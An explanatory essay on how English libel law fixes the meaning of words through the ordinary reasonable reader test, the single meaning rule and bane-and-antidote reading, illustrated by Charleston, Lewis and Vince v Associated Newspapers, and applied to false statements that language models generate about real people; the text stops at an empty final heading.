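# The ordinary reasonable reader and generated text: when English libel law would treat a model's output as a statement of fact

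## How English law decides what words mean

Libel is defamation (publishing a statement that damages a person's reputation) in permanent form, usually writing. Before a court in England and Wales can decide whether a statement is libellous, it has to settle what the statement means. The judge asks what the words would convey to the *ordinary reasonable reader*, a hypothetical person who is neither naive nor unduly suspicious, has read the whole publication, and notices what it implies as well as what it states. The judge does not consider what the writer intended or how actual readers took the words.

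Judges developed this test for newspapers, books and letters, all written by people. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce text about real people too. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), an alert by an American law firm, describes false output that includes invented lawsuits and criminal records in a tone that seems authoritative. According to Brabners' *3 potential ways generative AI could lead to defamation claims*, an undated note by an English law firm, no court in England and Wales had considered a libel claim over such output when the note was written. How the existing law would apply depends on whether a reader would take the output as a statement of fact, and whether that statement is the developer's (the company that trained the model).

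### The parts of a claim

A libel claimant must prove that the defendant published a defamatory statement about the claimant to at least one other person, as the High Court explained in *Allen v Times Newspapers Ltd* (2019). According to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025), UK law has no separate remedy for AI output, so someone defamed by a chatbot must prove the same things as someone defamed by a newspaper.

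*Publication* means communicating the words to at least one person other than the person they are about. So someone who asks a chatbot about himself and shows the answer to nobody has no claim over it.

The words must also refer to the claimant. In the 2026 ruling covered in Solicitors Journal's *Narinder Kaur v Laurence Fox* (2026), the judge held that five of eighteen publications did not defame the broadcaster Narinder Kaur, several of them because the words did not refer to her. But a writer can refer to a real person by accident. The case note *E Hulton and Co v Jones* describes a newspaper correspondent who made up "Artemus Jones" and placed him at a motor show in France with a woman who was not his wife. A real Artemus Jones, a barrister in North Wales, won £1,750. The Lord Chancellor, Loreburn (1909), in *Hulton & Co. v. Jones*, held that not intending to defame anyone is no defence.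 This is relevant to software that makes up details about names.

A meaning is *defamatory* if it passes two tests. It must attribute to the claimant conduct or views that offend the shared values of society, and be of a kind that would make people treat the claimant substantially worse. In *Judith Allison Pearson v Chief Constable of Essex Police & Anor*, Chamberlain (2026) took both tests from an earlier appeal.

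Section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013 added a requirement that the publication has caused, or is likely to cause, *serious harm* to the claimant's reputation. For a business, this means serious financial loss. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019) the Supreme Court held that serious harm depends on the actual impact of the words and not only on how bad they sound. A claim over a grave falsehood that reached only one sceptical friend may therefore fail, even if nobody disputes what the words mean. Courts usually consider serious harm separately from meaning. It formed no part of the trial on meaning in *Andy Ngo v Guardian News & Media Limited* (2025), for example.

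If the claimant gets this far, the defendant can still win with a defence. The first is truth, and the burden of proving it is on the defendant, as Sedley (2010) pointed out in *Ajinomoto Sweeteners v Asda Stores*. The second is honest opinion, for which the defendant must show that the statement was an opinion, that it indicated its basis at least in general terms, and that an honest person could have held the opinion on the facts that existed. A third defence protects publication on a matter of public interest.

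Judges often decide what the words mean at a short trial before the defendant has filed a defence, because nobody can prove an allegation true until the court has decided what the allegation is.

### The rules for finding meaning

In *Panagiotis Koutsogiannis v The Random House Group Ltd*, a banker's claim over a book about the rigging of the Libor interest rate, Nicklin (2019) distilled the earlier cases into thirteen principles that judges now repeat in their rulings. Steyn (2026) summarised the core of them in three short paragraphs in *Berg v Jones*, where Raphael Berg, Middle East editor of the BBC News website, sued the journalist Owen Jones over a long article about the BBC's coverage of Gaza.

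Reasonableness is the governing principle. The ordinary reasonable reader can read between the lines, and Nicklin allows this reader "a certain amount of loose thinking" that a lawyer would avoid. But a reader is unreasonable if they always pick the worst available meaning, because they are "avid for scandal", or always pick the mildest, because they are naive.

Courts assume that the ordinary reasonable reader has read the whole publication. One passage can aggravate or cancel the damaging effect of another, so they read the damaging passage (the *bane*) together with the correcting one (the *antidote*). The House of Lords considered the limits of this approach in Charleston v News Group Newspapers (1995), a case about a headline, a photograph and the text beneath.

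The publisher's intention is irrelevant. Neither side may call evidence beyond the publication itself, including evidence of how actual readers understood the words. The only exception is common knowledge. In *Andy Ngo v Guardian News & Media Limited*, the court accepted facts so familiar that "for practical purposes everybody knows them".

With no witnesses or surveys to consult, judges rely heavily on their own first impressions and take care to protect them. Collins Rice (2026), in *Stephen Belafonte v News Group Newspapers Limited*, read the article from *The Sun* once, quickly, and made notes before opening any of the case papers. She then tried to picture its readers, who would take in a brief item of celebrity gossip within seconds and move on. For the article about the BBC, Steyn pictured an intelligent reader scrolling through a long piece, who would keep its main points and an overall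 impression. The hypothetical reader therefore changes somewhat with the publication, although Nicklin warns judges against guessing too freely at what a given readership is like.

*Berg v Jones* also shows what judges mean by over-elaborate analysis. Berg's lawyers argued that the article accused him of deliberately breaching his duties of accuracy and impartiality. Steyn agreed that they could pick out a few sentences in support, but the article had not given her that impression. She noted that much of it pointed away from that reading, including the BBC leadership's rejection of the allegations and examples of Berg's work that were critical of Israel. Jones had left open whether the alleged bias was conscious. Steyn held that the article accused Berg of consistently failing to meet the BBC's standards of impartiality by shaping coverage to favour Israel, but not of deliberate wrongdoing.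 She was not asked to decide whether the accusation was justified.

### One meaning for many readers

Reasonable people may read the same sentence in different ways, but under the *single meaning rule* the court fixes one meaning and treats it as the right one. The standard account of the rule is Lord Justice Diplock's in *Slim v Daily Telegraph Ltd* (Denning, Diplock and Salmon, 1968).

That case concerned a riverside path in Hammersmith. A resident wrote to the *Daily Telegraph* that Horace Slim, who as town clerk had once signed the notice forbidding cycling on the path, was now legal adviser to a vitamin company and claimed its right to drive lorries there. The trial judge took this to imply that Slim had put improper pressure on council staff, and awarded him £3,500. The Court of Appeal overturned the award. The evidence had lasted six days, though Diplock remarked, in a passage quoted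 in the case note *Courts to Settle upon a single meaning if disputed*, that a literate reader would have needed no more than 60 seconds to read either of the two letters in dispute.

Diplock conceded that the millions who buy a popular newspaper will understand an ambiguous passage differently, but wrote that the only meaning that matters is the one that readers "as reasonable men should have collectively understood". He traced the rule to the jury. Jurors in theory had to be unanimous, and the damages depended on the meaning, so they had to agree on a meaning first.

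Sedley called the single meaning rule "anomalous, frequently otiose and, where not otiose, unjust". The supermarket Asda had labelled some of its food "No hidden nasties" and advertised that it did not contain the sweetener aspartame. A manufacturer of aspartame sued for malicious falsehood, a wrong related to libel. The trial judge found that a substantial number of shoppers would think aspartame might be harmful, while a substantial number would think only that the food suited people who objected to aspartame. The judge applied the single meaning rule and chose the second meaning, so the manufacturer lost. The Court of Appeal held that the rule does not apply to malicious falsehood, but it could not change the rule in libel.

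There are respectable arguments for the single meaning rule. Asda's counsel argued that a test of the author's intention would favour defendants too much, and that a free choice among several meanings would give claimants every advantage. Lord Nicholls, in a 2002 Privy Council appeal, admitted that the rule was artificial but still thought it fair and workable. Under it, a claimant can lose although a large minority of readers took the damaging meaning, or win although many readers saw nothing wrong. Even if only one person reads a chatbot's reply, the court asks what the ordinary reasonable reader would have understood by it, and that person's own understanding does not settle the matter.

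### What the words imply

Most defamatory meanings are at least partly implied. The leading authority is the House of Lords' decision in *Lewis v. Daily Telegraph Ltd* (1964). On 23 December 1958, the *Daily Telegraph* and the *Daily Mail* each reported on the front page that the City of London Fraud Squad was inquiring into the affairs of Rubber Improvement Ltd, and each named its chairman, John Lewis. The police were in fact inquiring, but Lewis and the company argued that readers would also infer that they were guilty of fraud. Two juries, one for each newspaper, awarded them £217,000 altogether.

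Lord Reid explained that the *natural and ordinary meaning* of words includes both what they state and what an ordinary person without special knowledge will infer from them. Reporting an inquiry into a company's affairs is harmless in itself, since a statistician might be conducting it. The harm came from what readers would infer on learning that the fraud squad was conducting it.

Lord Reid thought ordinary readers would stop short of inferring guilt. He imagined a group of them discussing the paragraph. One might say that if the fraud squad was after these people they must be guilty, but the others would tell him to be fair and suggest waiting to see whether the police brought a charge. Lord Devlin reached the same result by separating the steps in the inference. News of an inquiry may suggest grounds for suspicion, and news of suspicion may suggest guilt, but a reader who went straight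 from an inquiry to guilt would be taking both steps at once. The House ordered new trials because the judge had left the juries free to find that the words meant the plaintiffs were guilty. Only Lord Morris thought the words could bear that meaning.

Devlin warned, however, that loose talk about suspicion easily leaves the impression that the suspicion is well founded. Anyone who wants to report a suspicion without implying guilt, he said, has to choose words very carefully.

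Some implications are clear only to readers who know a fact that is not on the page. Such a meaning is called a *true innuendo*, and the claimant has to set out the outside fact and prove it. In Devlin's example, a newspaper reports that a man went into a named house, which damages him only among readers who know that the house is a brothel. If the newspaper reports that he went into a brothel, nine out of ten readers will draw the same conclusion from the words alone, so that conclusion is part of their natural and ordinary meaning.

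Cassidy v Daily Mirror (1929) is the usual illustration. A man known as Corrigan let a photographer take his picture at Hurst Park races with a woman he said he was going to marry, and the *Daily Mirror* printed it. According to Papers Past's *Peculiar Libel Appeal*, a newspaper report of July 1929, the caption named the pair as "Mr Corrigan, the racehorse owner, and Miss Muriel Harrold" and added that their engagement had been announced. His real name was Cassidy, and he had a wife, whom neither the picture nor the caption mentioned. But people who knew her as a married woman could infer that Corrigan was single, and so that she had been living with a man who was not her husband. She sued for libel and a jury awarded her £500, which the Court of Appeal upheld by two judges to one. Lord Justice Greer dissented because the newspaper had no reason to know that Corrigan was married. The majority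 held that this made no difference. The case note *Cassidy v Daily Mirror* quotes Lord Justice Scrutton, who held a man liable for the reasonable inferences from his words "whether he foresaw them or not".

### How grave the meaning is

An invented example brings these rules together. A local newsletter prints two sentences, both true:

> The treasurer resigned on Monday. On Tuesday police came to the office.

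The writer has stated that the treasurer resigned and that the police visited, but not that the two events are connected. The treasurer may have left for a better job, and the police may have been returning a stolen bicycle. Most readers will still infer a connection, because the sentences follow each other in order of time and there would otherwise be little reason to print them together. That connection is an *implied meaning*. Readers need no special knowledge to infer it, so it is part of the natural and ordinary meaning and not a true innuendo. It would be a true innuendo if the damaging inference depended on something only members knew, such as that the treasurer alone could sign the cheques and the account was empty.

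The court must also decide how strong the implication is. Since Chase v News Group Newspapers (2002), judges have used three levels of gravity, called Chase levels. The level determines what a defendant must prove to establish the defence of truth.

| Level | What the newsletter would mean | What its publisher would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Guilt | The treasurer committed a crime, probably theft | That the treasurer committed it |
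| 2. Grounds to suspect | There are reasonable grounds to suspect the treasurer of a crime | Facts that gave reasonable grounds for suspicion |
| 3. Grounds to investigate | There are grounds to investigate whether the treasurer committed a crime | Facts that justified an investigation |

On the reasoning in *Lewis*, level 1 seems unavailable, since the reader would have to infer an inquiry from the visit, then suspicion, then guilt. Level 3 seems the likeliest finding, though a judge could reasonably choose level 2. At either level, it would not be enough for the publisher to prove that the treasurer resigned and that the police came. Adding "Auditors had found £40,000 missing" would make the meaning more serious, while adding "Officers were returning a stolen bicycle" would probably remove the defamatory meaning altogether. The levels are shorthand, and Collins Rice treats them as points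 on a spectrum. Nicklin mentions an earlier judge who found "cogent grounds to suspect", somewhere between the top two.

Chamberlain decided a real case similar to the newsletter's. Essex Police had published statements about officers visiting a woman's home after a complaint that a social media post had incited racial hatred. The woman, the journalist Allison Pearson, sued. Her counsel argued that references to an interview under caution and to prosecutors implied reasonable grounds for suspicion. Chamberlain thought readers would see these as ordinary procedure, and he found a meaning at level 3. The police later added an update saying they would take no further action. Read as a whole, the updated page was no longer defamatory of her on this point, because the update was a complete antidote to the earlier text.

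Under the *repetition rule*, courts generally treat a person who reports another's allegation as having made it, so attributing an allegation to someone else does not usually reduce its gravity. In Devlin's words, "a hearsay statement is the same as a direct statement". If the newsletter printed "Members say the treasurer stole the money", its publisher would have to prove the theft, and proving that members said so would not be enough. Similarly, opening a chatbot's reply with "according to news reports" does not automatically protect it.

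The Court of Appeal's *Hemming v Poulton and others Summary* (2025) shows a limit to the repetition rule. John Hemming argued that a video reporting an allegation against him had to bear the full meaning of the original allegation, unless it also contained an antidote strong enough to neutralise it. The court disagreed, because meaning is still what the ordinary reasonable reader takes from the whole publication. A publication that simply repeats an allegation, or endorses it, will usually carry the allegation's full gravity, but one that signals real distance from it may not.

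### Text from a language model

A language model is a program that writes a reply by calculating how probable each word or fragment of a word is as the next one, picking one, adding it to the text, and repeating the process until the reply is complete. During training, the model predicts the next fragment over an enormous quantity of writing, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers behind its calculations to reduce its errors. Further training makes the replies more useful and more accurate. But no step in the basic process checks a sentence against the world, and a false sentence can be as probable and fluent as a true one. Errors are a particular risk with names, because a model may attach to a person whatever tends to appear near the name. Many products now run a web search and give the results to the model, which helps, though the model can still combine the details wrongly. UK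 Human Rights Blog describes how Microsoft's assistant Copilot presented a journalist named Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes that he had only reported on from court.

Suppose an English reader had seen that output and Bernklau had sued in London. The text's meaning would hardly be in doubt, since it presented him as guilty, which is level 1. Judges decide separately whether a text states fact or opinion, again by asking how the ordinary reasonable reader would take it. As Steyn notes, that reader may well take a conclusion given without the facts behind it as a statement of fact, while one that clearly rests on other material is more likely to come across as opinion. She also cautions against deciding meaning and opinion in isolation, because the answer to one may help answer the other. In *Berg v Jones* she held that the allegation of bias was a statement of opinion, largely because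 Jones had plainly based it on published journalism that readers could judge for themselves.

The reader's impression of a text does not determine who is legally responsible for it. Jones maintained that an editor at Drop Site News had written the article's five-paragraph introduction, and Steyn noted that Jones might deny responsibility for publishing it. She still read the introduction with the rest of the article, because the reader would have, and left the question of responsibility to be decided later. For generated text, responsibility could be harder to decide than meaning. Wills, in an article on how English and Canadian libel law may treat language models, describes a chain that can run from the developer, through companies that build the model into their own software, to whoever controls the interface and the person using it. These parties may agree by contract who will bear the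 cost of a claim, but Wills sets such contracts aside and asks whom the law would hold responsible without them.

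## Charleston v News Group Newspapers (1995): a headline, a photograph and the text beneath

Anne Charleston and Ian Smith played Madge and Harold Bishop, a married couple in the Australian soap opera *Neighbours*. The *News of the World*, a British Sunday tabloid, printed an article about them under the headline "Strewth! What's Harold up to with our Madge?" and the sub-heading "Porn shocker for Neighbours stars". Two captioned photographs seemed to show the actors in pornographic poses.

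Van Loon (1995), in *Context and Mode of Publication Relevant to Libel Action*, describes the fake pictures as photographs of a computer game's screen display. The game's makers had put the actors' faces on the near-naked bodies of models. The newspaper explained this in the text of the article and called Charleston and Smith the "unwitting" stars of the game. It also strongly criticised the game's makers, according to *Charleston & Smith v News Group Newspapers Ltd*, a summary by the barristers' chambers 5RB.

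The actors sued the newspaper's publisher and its editor. According to Tan (1994), in *No libel action against defamatory photographs*, a law report for *The Independent*, they claimed that the headlines, photographs and captions meant that they had behaved reprehensibly by posing for pornographic photographs. They accepted that anyone who read all of the text would realise that the pictures were mock-ups, but argued that a substantial number of "limited readers" would look only at the headline and the pictures and think the worse of the actors. They wanted damages for the harm to their reputations among those readers.

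Mr Justice Blofeld struck the claim out, ending it before trial because it could not succeed in law. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision in December 1993, as did the House of Lords in March 1995, and all eight appeal judges agreed that the claim should not go to a jury.

### Why the Court of Appeal rejected the claim

Lord Justice Farquharson held that a publisher is entitled to have the court consider the whole publication, and that a claimant cannot pick out one part and ignore the passages that qualify or negate it. He accepted that a headline and its text may contain two separate libels, both of which the publisher must justify, but he did not think this made the headline a separate publication. He also thought it wise to decide a page's meaning from its contents alone, because a page affects different people differently.

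Farquharson was uncomfortable with the outcome because he thought the actors had been treated badly and arguably deserved a remedy, which the law did not provide. Lord Justice Butler-Sloss agreed with the actors that the headings, photographs and captions could be defamatory on their own, but the actors had no authority for suing over a headline and photograph when the full article corrected the impression they gave.

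### Lord Bridge's reasoning

In the House of Lords, Lord Bridge began from the actors' concession that the publication as a whole did not defame them. He had only to decide whether they could sue because some people had read only part of it. Extracts in the case note *Charleston and Another v News Group Newspapers Ltd and Another* show that he turned first to precedent. The textbook *Duncan and Neill on Defamation* summarised what he called "a long and unbroken line of authority" that a claimant cannot complain of an isolated passage if other parts of the article throw a different light on it.

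Lord Bridge then explained why the argument about limited readers conflicted with two basic principles of libel. The first is the test of the ordinary reasonable reader, which applied because the actors did not allege a true innuendo. The second is the single meaning rule, under which, in his account, jurors must decide both the verdict and damages on the assumption that all readers understood the publication in the same sense. Lewis (2024) quotes this part of the speech at length in *Dale Vince OBE v Associated Newspapers Limited*, a High Court ruling on a newspaper headline.

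Under these principles, the actors also could not call a witness to say that he had seen only the headline and the pictures and had been shocked. Lord Bridge thought they were trying to achieve the same result by inviting the jury to infer that different groups had read different parts of the page and so understood it differently. Tan (1995) reports in *Libel cannot be based on just the headlines* that Lord Bridge held that allowing this would destroy the principle of a single meaning.

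The single meaning rule stops a court from recognising two readers, one who stops at the pictures and one who reads on, but it does not determine which of them the court should choose. A judge could follow the rule and still decide that the typical reader of a Sunday tabloid stops at the pictures. Lord Bridge ruled this out by holding that people who looked only at the headlines and photographs could hardly count as ordinary, reasonable and fair-minded. This is a judgement about how people ought to read, and it would hold even if most buyers of the *News of the World* did not read that way. In *Carruthers v Associated Newspapers* (2019), which Lewis also quotes, Nicklin acknowledged that some people give up after the headline and the first few paragraphs, but said the law had clearly established that "such readers are not reasonable readers".

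Suppose that 100,000 people see a page and 40,000 of them look only at the headline and photograph. On the actors' argument, a jury could award damages for the false impression left on the 40,000. On Lord Bridge's reasoning, the actors receive nothing, because the law treats all 100,000 as having read the explanation. If the explanation is too weak to correct the impression given by the headline, the jury must assess damages as though all 100,000 had taken the damaging meaning, including any who read the text and were not misled.

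Lord Nicholls, concurring, accepted that the rule can disadvantage either side in this way. Parliament's later serious harm test may have given publishers an advantage, because a publisher who loses on meaning can still argue that few readers thought worse of the claimant, while a claimant who loses on meaning has no chance to show that many did.

### Lord Nicholls and the buried correction

Lord Nicholls kept to the single standard of the ordinary reader, though he put the actors' case well. He said that anyone unversed in libel law would think it common sense for a newspaper to answer for a defamatory headline, because it had chosen the headline for its own purposes and knew that some people would read nothing else. But the law had long ago "headed firmly in a different direction". He called the single standard "a crude yardstick", because readers of popular newspapers vary enormously in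 how they read, but he could not see how to keep it while dividing the readers of one article into groups.

He added, however, that text will not always cure a defamatory headline and that much depends on the layout. "Those who print defamatory headlines are playing with fire," he warned. The ordinary reader might not notice curative words further down an article, and would be even less likely to notice them on a continuation page. Lord Bridge likewise said that whether text neutralises a headline would sometimes be a "nicely balanced question" for a jury, who would consider how serious the libel was, how the text was worded, and how the publisher had set out the whole.

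Two of the Court of Appeal judges had already voiced similar doubts. Nolan LJ warned against assuming that mere words in the same publication could always provide an effective antidote. Butler-Sloss LJ expected that courts might one day have to weigh the immediate impact, size and position of photographs, particularly in tabloids, against an explanation that the reasonable average reader might not reach.

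None of this helped Charleston and Smith, because they had conceded that the text was a sufficient antidote. The House of Lords therefore never ruled on whether the explanation was prominent enough. The case establishes that a claimant cannot sue over the headline and photographs alone, but not that a paragraph of explanation will cure every headline and photograph.

The qualification is also hard to reconcile with the rule, because an ordinary reasonable reader who has read everything should not fail to notice something. Mrs Justice Sharp offered the best answer in *Dee v Telegraph Media Group* (2010), where a tennis player sued over coverage that labelled him the world's worst professional. New Law Journal's *Libel and slander* (2010) describes the problem as that of an article split between the front page and later pages. Sharp held that the key question was whether the items were "sufficiently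 closely connected as to be regarded as a single publication". If they were, the ordinary reasonable reader is taken to have read all of them, although many actual readers would have read only one. But how a newspaper separates and presents the items could still affect their meaning, because a reader gives more weight to what is prominent.

On this view, the hypothetical reader finds the correction on page five, but has already formed an impression from page one that a few mild words may not shift. Mr Justice Warby reasoned similarly in *Spicer v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2019), another case in Lewis's judgment. He noted that readers reasonably tend to give weight to whatever is most prominent and most negative, so a headline can create a libel even if the text contains none. This approach preserves most of what Lord Nicholls wanted, but it is less generous to claimants than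 his words, since he seemed ready to accept that an ordinary reader might miss the correction altogether.

Courts must also decide how much counts as the "whole publication". A book counts as a whole, although few people read every book from cover to cover. In *Poulter v Times Newspapers* (2018), Nicklin held that the ordinary reasonable reader of two connected articles in the same newspaper would have read both. The law on hyperlinks is less certain. In another 2018 case, about a blog post that invited readers to watch a television interview, he declined to set a fixed rule that the reader has followed every link, and said that everything would depend on context.

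### From Chalmers v Payne to Mitchell v Faber

The case note *Chalmers v Payne* preserves the best-known statement of the whole-publication rule, by Baron Alderson in 1835. One part of the publication contained something disreputable about the plaintiff, but the conclusion removed it. The jury had to decide whether the publication as a whole would injure his character, because "the bane and the antidote must be taken together". Lord Bridge drew on the same idea in *Charleston* 160 years later, when the disreputable material included a photograph.

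Alderson told the jury how to read the words and left the decision to them. Later judges had to decide when the antidote was so clear that the question need not go to a jury. The usual authority is Lord Justice Hirst's judgment in *Mitchell v Faber and Faber*. The case note *Mitchell v Faber and Faber Limited* cites a 1998 law report, but a second note, *Mitchell v Faber and Faber*, dates the decision to March 1994, a year before the House of Lords decided *Charleston*. Hirst held that when words are capable of being defamatory in themselves, a judge should rule that the surrounding context removes their defamatory meaning "only in the clearest of cases". The question was generally, though perhaps not always, one for the jury.

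*Charleston* met this standard easily because of the concession. Where the claimant concedes nothing, the judge has to compare the headline with the text in detail. Mr Justice Eady (2010) did this in *Wright v Gregson & Ors* for four articles in one local newspaper and reached different results.

Kevin Wright founded Bobby's Fund, named after his son, to pay for the boy's cancer treatment and later to help other patients. In January 2009 the *Express and Echo*, a Devon newspaper, ran the front-page headline "Bobby's dad: 'I'll use fund to buy a mansion'". Wright alleged that this meant he was about to spend money raised for sick children on a lavish home for his family. But the front-page article also reported his statement that the property would be a retreat for sick children, and on page 4 the newspaper added that he would pay the organisation rent to live there. A second article four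 days later had similar headlines but mentioned the rent on the front page, in the paragraph immediately after the words Wright complained of. Eady held that neither article could bear the meaning Wright alleged.

The third article appeared that November, under the headline "Kevin Wright in new charity row" and beside a large photograph of him. It concerned a different charity, whose collectors had allegedly worked in the street without a licence. The newspaper's lawyer pointed out that, according to the text, another man had set up and headed this charity. Eady still let the claim go ahead, because a jury could reasonably find that the article defamed Wright. The headline and photograph put him at the centre of the row, and the opening paragraph described the fundraisers as working "under" him.

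He also let Wright sue over an editorial in the same issue, which referred to Wright's "altruistic efforts". Eady thought a jury might well take the phrase as heavy irony. So words that look favourable in isolation are not necessarily an antidote.

Judges now usually decide meaning themselves, so Hirst's concern about taking a question away from a jury matters less in practice than it did in the 1990s. They still compare bane and antidote in the same way. When Chamberlain found that an update on a police web page was a complete antidote to the earlier text, he was deciding what the page meant without a jury.

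### What kind of correction worked

Four features of the explanation in the *News of the World* help to account for its effect. It told readers specifically how the game's makers had produced the pictures and that the actors had not consented. It appeared in the text beside the headline and photographs, and it came from the same publisher. It also addressed the same allegation. The damaging impression was that the actors had posed for the pictures, and a reader who learned how the makers had produced them could no longer believe that.

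The House of Lords did not set these features out as a test, and the concession meant it did not need to, but they are still a useful guide to weaker corrections. If the *News of the World* had printed a general notice that some of its photographs were altered, a reader would not have known whether the notice applied to these. If a rival newspaper had exposed the fakes the same morning, the exposure would not have been part of the page in dispute. In Wright's case, Eady excluded even other articles from the same newspaper's campaign, which Wright wanted to rely on as context. The statement that another man headed the charity also did not answer the allegation that the collectors were working under Wright. Generated text, such as the paragraph behind the American case *Battle v Microsoft*, can be compared in the same way.

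### For and against the rule

The best argument for the whole-publication rule is that it protects publishers who explain themselves. A newspaper that exposes a hoax usually has to describe the hoax, and a historian who clears someone of a crime has to name the crime. If claimants could sue over the description alone, publishers could not safely print the rebuttal. A short headline can also rarely include every qualification. Sharp linked her approach in *Dee* to freedom of expression, which in her view includes some flexibility in how people present information.

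The rule also makes the law more certain. An editor can check a page against one hypothetical reader before it goes to press. Under the actors' approach, the parties would have to argue about how many people had stopped at the headline, how many at the second paragraph, and what each group believed. This would make libel trials, which are already expensive, more so.

Some judges do not accept that the single meaning rule is artificial. Warby rejected that criticism in *NT1 v Google* (2018), describing the principles in *Charleston* as the product of centuries of dealing with words and reputation. According to the case note *Oriental Daily Publisher Ltd v Ming Pao Holdings Ltd*, Lord Neuberger defended the rule on broader grounds in a Hong Kong appeal, observing that courts also settle on one meaning for statutes, contracts and notices, so there is nothing peculiar about doing it in libel.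 The comparison is less convincing for the front of a tabloid, because people who sign a contract can fairly be expected to have read it, while a newspaper designs a headline and a photograph to attract people who have not yet decided to read anything.

The objection to the rule is strongest here, because courts must assume that readers read the text beneath a headline when many do not, and a publisher can profit from the difference. Any real damage to Charleston and Smith was among people who saw the pictures and moved on, but the law treats those people as though they had read the explanation. In *The Headline Problem in Defamation Law*, an alert from an American law firm, Wrigley, Beisell and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about Illinois and Ohio, where courts often rely on the body of an article to excuse a misleading headline although many readers never read further.

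The argument from fairness only partly answers this. It justifies counting an explanation in the publisher's favour, but not counting it for readers whom the publisher expects never to see it. A newspaper could give every reader the explanation by printing the headline "Fake porn pictures of Neighbours stars", though that headline would be duller. The argument from certainty is also weaker than it looks, because the outcome can still depend on a "nicely balanced question" about layout.

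A more moderate rule would keep the single reader but let the court decide how much of a particular page that reader would read. Lord Nicholls's remarks about buried corrections come close to this. The rule would catch the worst pages without requiring anyone to count readers, but editors would find it harder to predict the result, and judges would have to guess at reading habits with no evidence. It is probably still the better rule for tabloid layouts, where the publisher controls the headline, the picture and how far the correction is from them.

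Others would go further and attack the single meaning rule, the main support for Lord Bridge's argument. Inforrm's *The fiction at the heart of defamation claims* (2011) recounts that in *Ajinomoto*, where the Court of Appeal refused to extend the rule to malicious falsehood, Lord Justice Rimer remarked that if the rule struck a fair balance in libel, this would seem to be "the result of luck rather than judgment". Scott's *O! they have lived long on the alms-basket of words* assesses a proposal to repeal the rule as part of an effort to make libel simpler and cheaper. The *Defamation and Malicious Publication (Scotland) Act 2021 Explanatory Notes* (2021) describe a smaller step by the Scottish Parliament, which excluded the rule from claims for malicious publication but left it in place for defamation.

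Trial judges in England cannot depart from *Charleston*, because decisions of the House of Lords bind them. In 2024, Lewis dealt with a claim over another newspaper page whose text corrected its headline and photographs, and wrote that the principles in *Charleston* were neither uncertain nor developing. A 2026 ruling dealt with a similar layout under data protection law.

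## Vince v Associated Newspapers (2024 to 2026): the same layout under two laws

On 9 June 2023 the *Daily Mail* printed a page with much the same layout as the one in *Charleston*. The headline, "Labour repays £100,000 to 'sex harassment' donor", ran directly above two photographs of Dale Vince, a green-energy businessman who had given the Labour Party £1.5 million. But the donor in the headline was Davide Serra, a City financier. A tribunal had ordered Serra's firm to pay £32,000 to a former colleague who had sued for sexual harassment.

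The photographs showed Vince at protests by Just Stop Oil, a climate campaign he helped to fund. The newspaper had circled his face in one of them and printed no photograph of Serra. The text named Serra in the second paragraph. It first mentioned Vince in the fourth, as Tobitt reports in *Dale Vince wins damages on appeal over 'unfair' Daily Mail headline juxtaposition* (2026).

The article had gone online at 10pm the previous evening in Mail+, the newspaper's digital edition, with "sex pest donor" in the headline. Staff replaced the photographs of Vince with one of Serra 47 minutes later. According to the High Court's judgment in *Dale Vince v Associated Newspapers Limited* (2025), they did not change "sex pest" to "sex harassment" until the next morning. The print edition kept the photographs of Vince, and a copy on PressReader, a digital newspaper service, showed them until October.

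The Court of Appeal's *Dale Vince v. Associated Newspapers Limited* (2026) sets out the night editor Andrew Gregory's evidence about how this happened. He had two stories about Labour donors and room for one. He led with Serra as the better story, but wanted to use the new pictures of Vince, who had joined a protest that day. He thought it "legally essential" for the text to distinguish the two men and told his staff to make sure it did, which was sound advice under *Charleston*.

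### The libel claim

Vince sued for libel in October 2023 and sought up to £100,000. Like the actors in *Charleston*, he accepted that anyone who read the text would quickly realise he was not the man accused. His lawyers therefore pleaded a true innuendo, a meaning that depends on a fact outside the publication.

Vince's lawyers said some readers knew that headlines, prominent photographs and captions in the popular press accurately summarise the articles beneath them, and so knew they had no need to read on. His barrister, Godwin Busuttil, made the ingenious argument that *Charleston* governs only the natural and ordinary meaning, and that a court should treat readers with this special knowledge as having read only what they did read.

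Lewis struck the claim out in July 2024. He held that a reader with outside knowledge still reads the whole article. Busuttil had relied on the 2018 case about a blog post that linked to a television interview. In that case, Nicklin suggested that a claimant could plead an innuendo based on the interview. But Lewis pointed out that readers who had seen the interview would have known something extra. Nicklin had not suggested that a claimant could use an innuendo to remove part of the text.

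Lewis also doubted that the outside fact was a fact. At most, it was some readers' opinion that headlines are always accurate summaries. Vince's own case contradicted that opinion, because he was complaining that this headline and these photographs did not summarise the article. The newspaper's barrister, Alexandra Marzec, added that every claimant in Vince's position could plead the same thing, so by accepting it the High Court would in effect be reversing the House of Lords. Lord Justice Warby refused Vince permission to appeal that October.

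### A second claim about the same page

By then Vince had started another claim, this one under the UK GDPR, the version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation that remained in British law after Brexit. It covers the *processing* of *personal data*, which means almost anything done, at least by automated means, with information about an identifiable living person. The duties fall on the *controller*, whoever decides why and how to process the data. Article 5(1)(a) requires controllers to process personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". Article 5(1)(d) requires the data to be accurate, and Article 82 entitles people to compensation for damage that a breach causes.

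Associated Newspapers, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, accepted that placing the photographs beside the headline was processing. Vince argued that the layout was unfair because it misled people, particularly those who read only part of the article. He did not rely on the duty of accuracy. He claimed for distress, damage to his reputation, and £903.50 in solicitors' fees for getting the copy removed from PressReader.

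In June 2025 Mr Justice Swift dismissed the claim. He thought it was an abuse of the court's process, because Vince could have brought it with the libel claim but had issued it separately, after Lewis had heard argument in the libel case and before Lewis gave judgment. He also thought the claim would have failed anyway. Vince was complaining that a publication had misled readers and damaged his reputation, which is what libel law is for. Swift held that the law would be incoherent if a court assessed the fairness of such a publication without considering all of it.

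In *Pacini v Dow Jones* (2024), which the High Court quotes, another judge, Richard Spearman KC, had already raised a difficulty with this. He asked what should happen if a court finds words innocuous but real readers react badly to them. He recalled an old case in which a court held that words could not suggest to ordinary people that a bank was in trouble, although they had caused a run on it. Spearman was inclined to think that a judge deciding fairness should be free to consider what had really happened. Swift answered that it depended on what the claimant was complaining about.

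### The Court of Appeal and the casual reader

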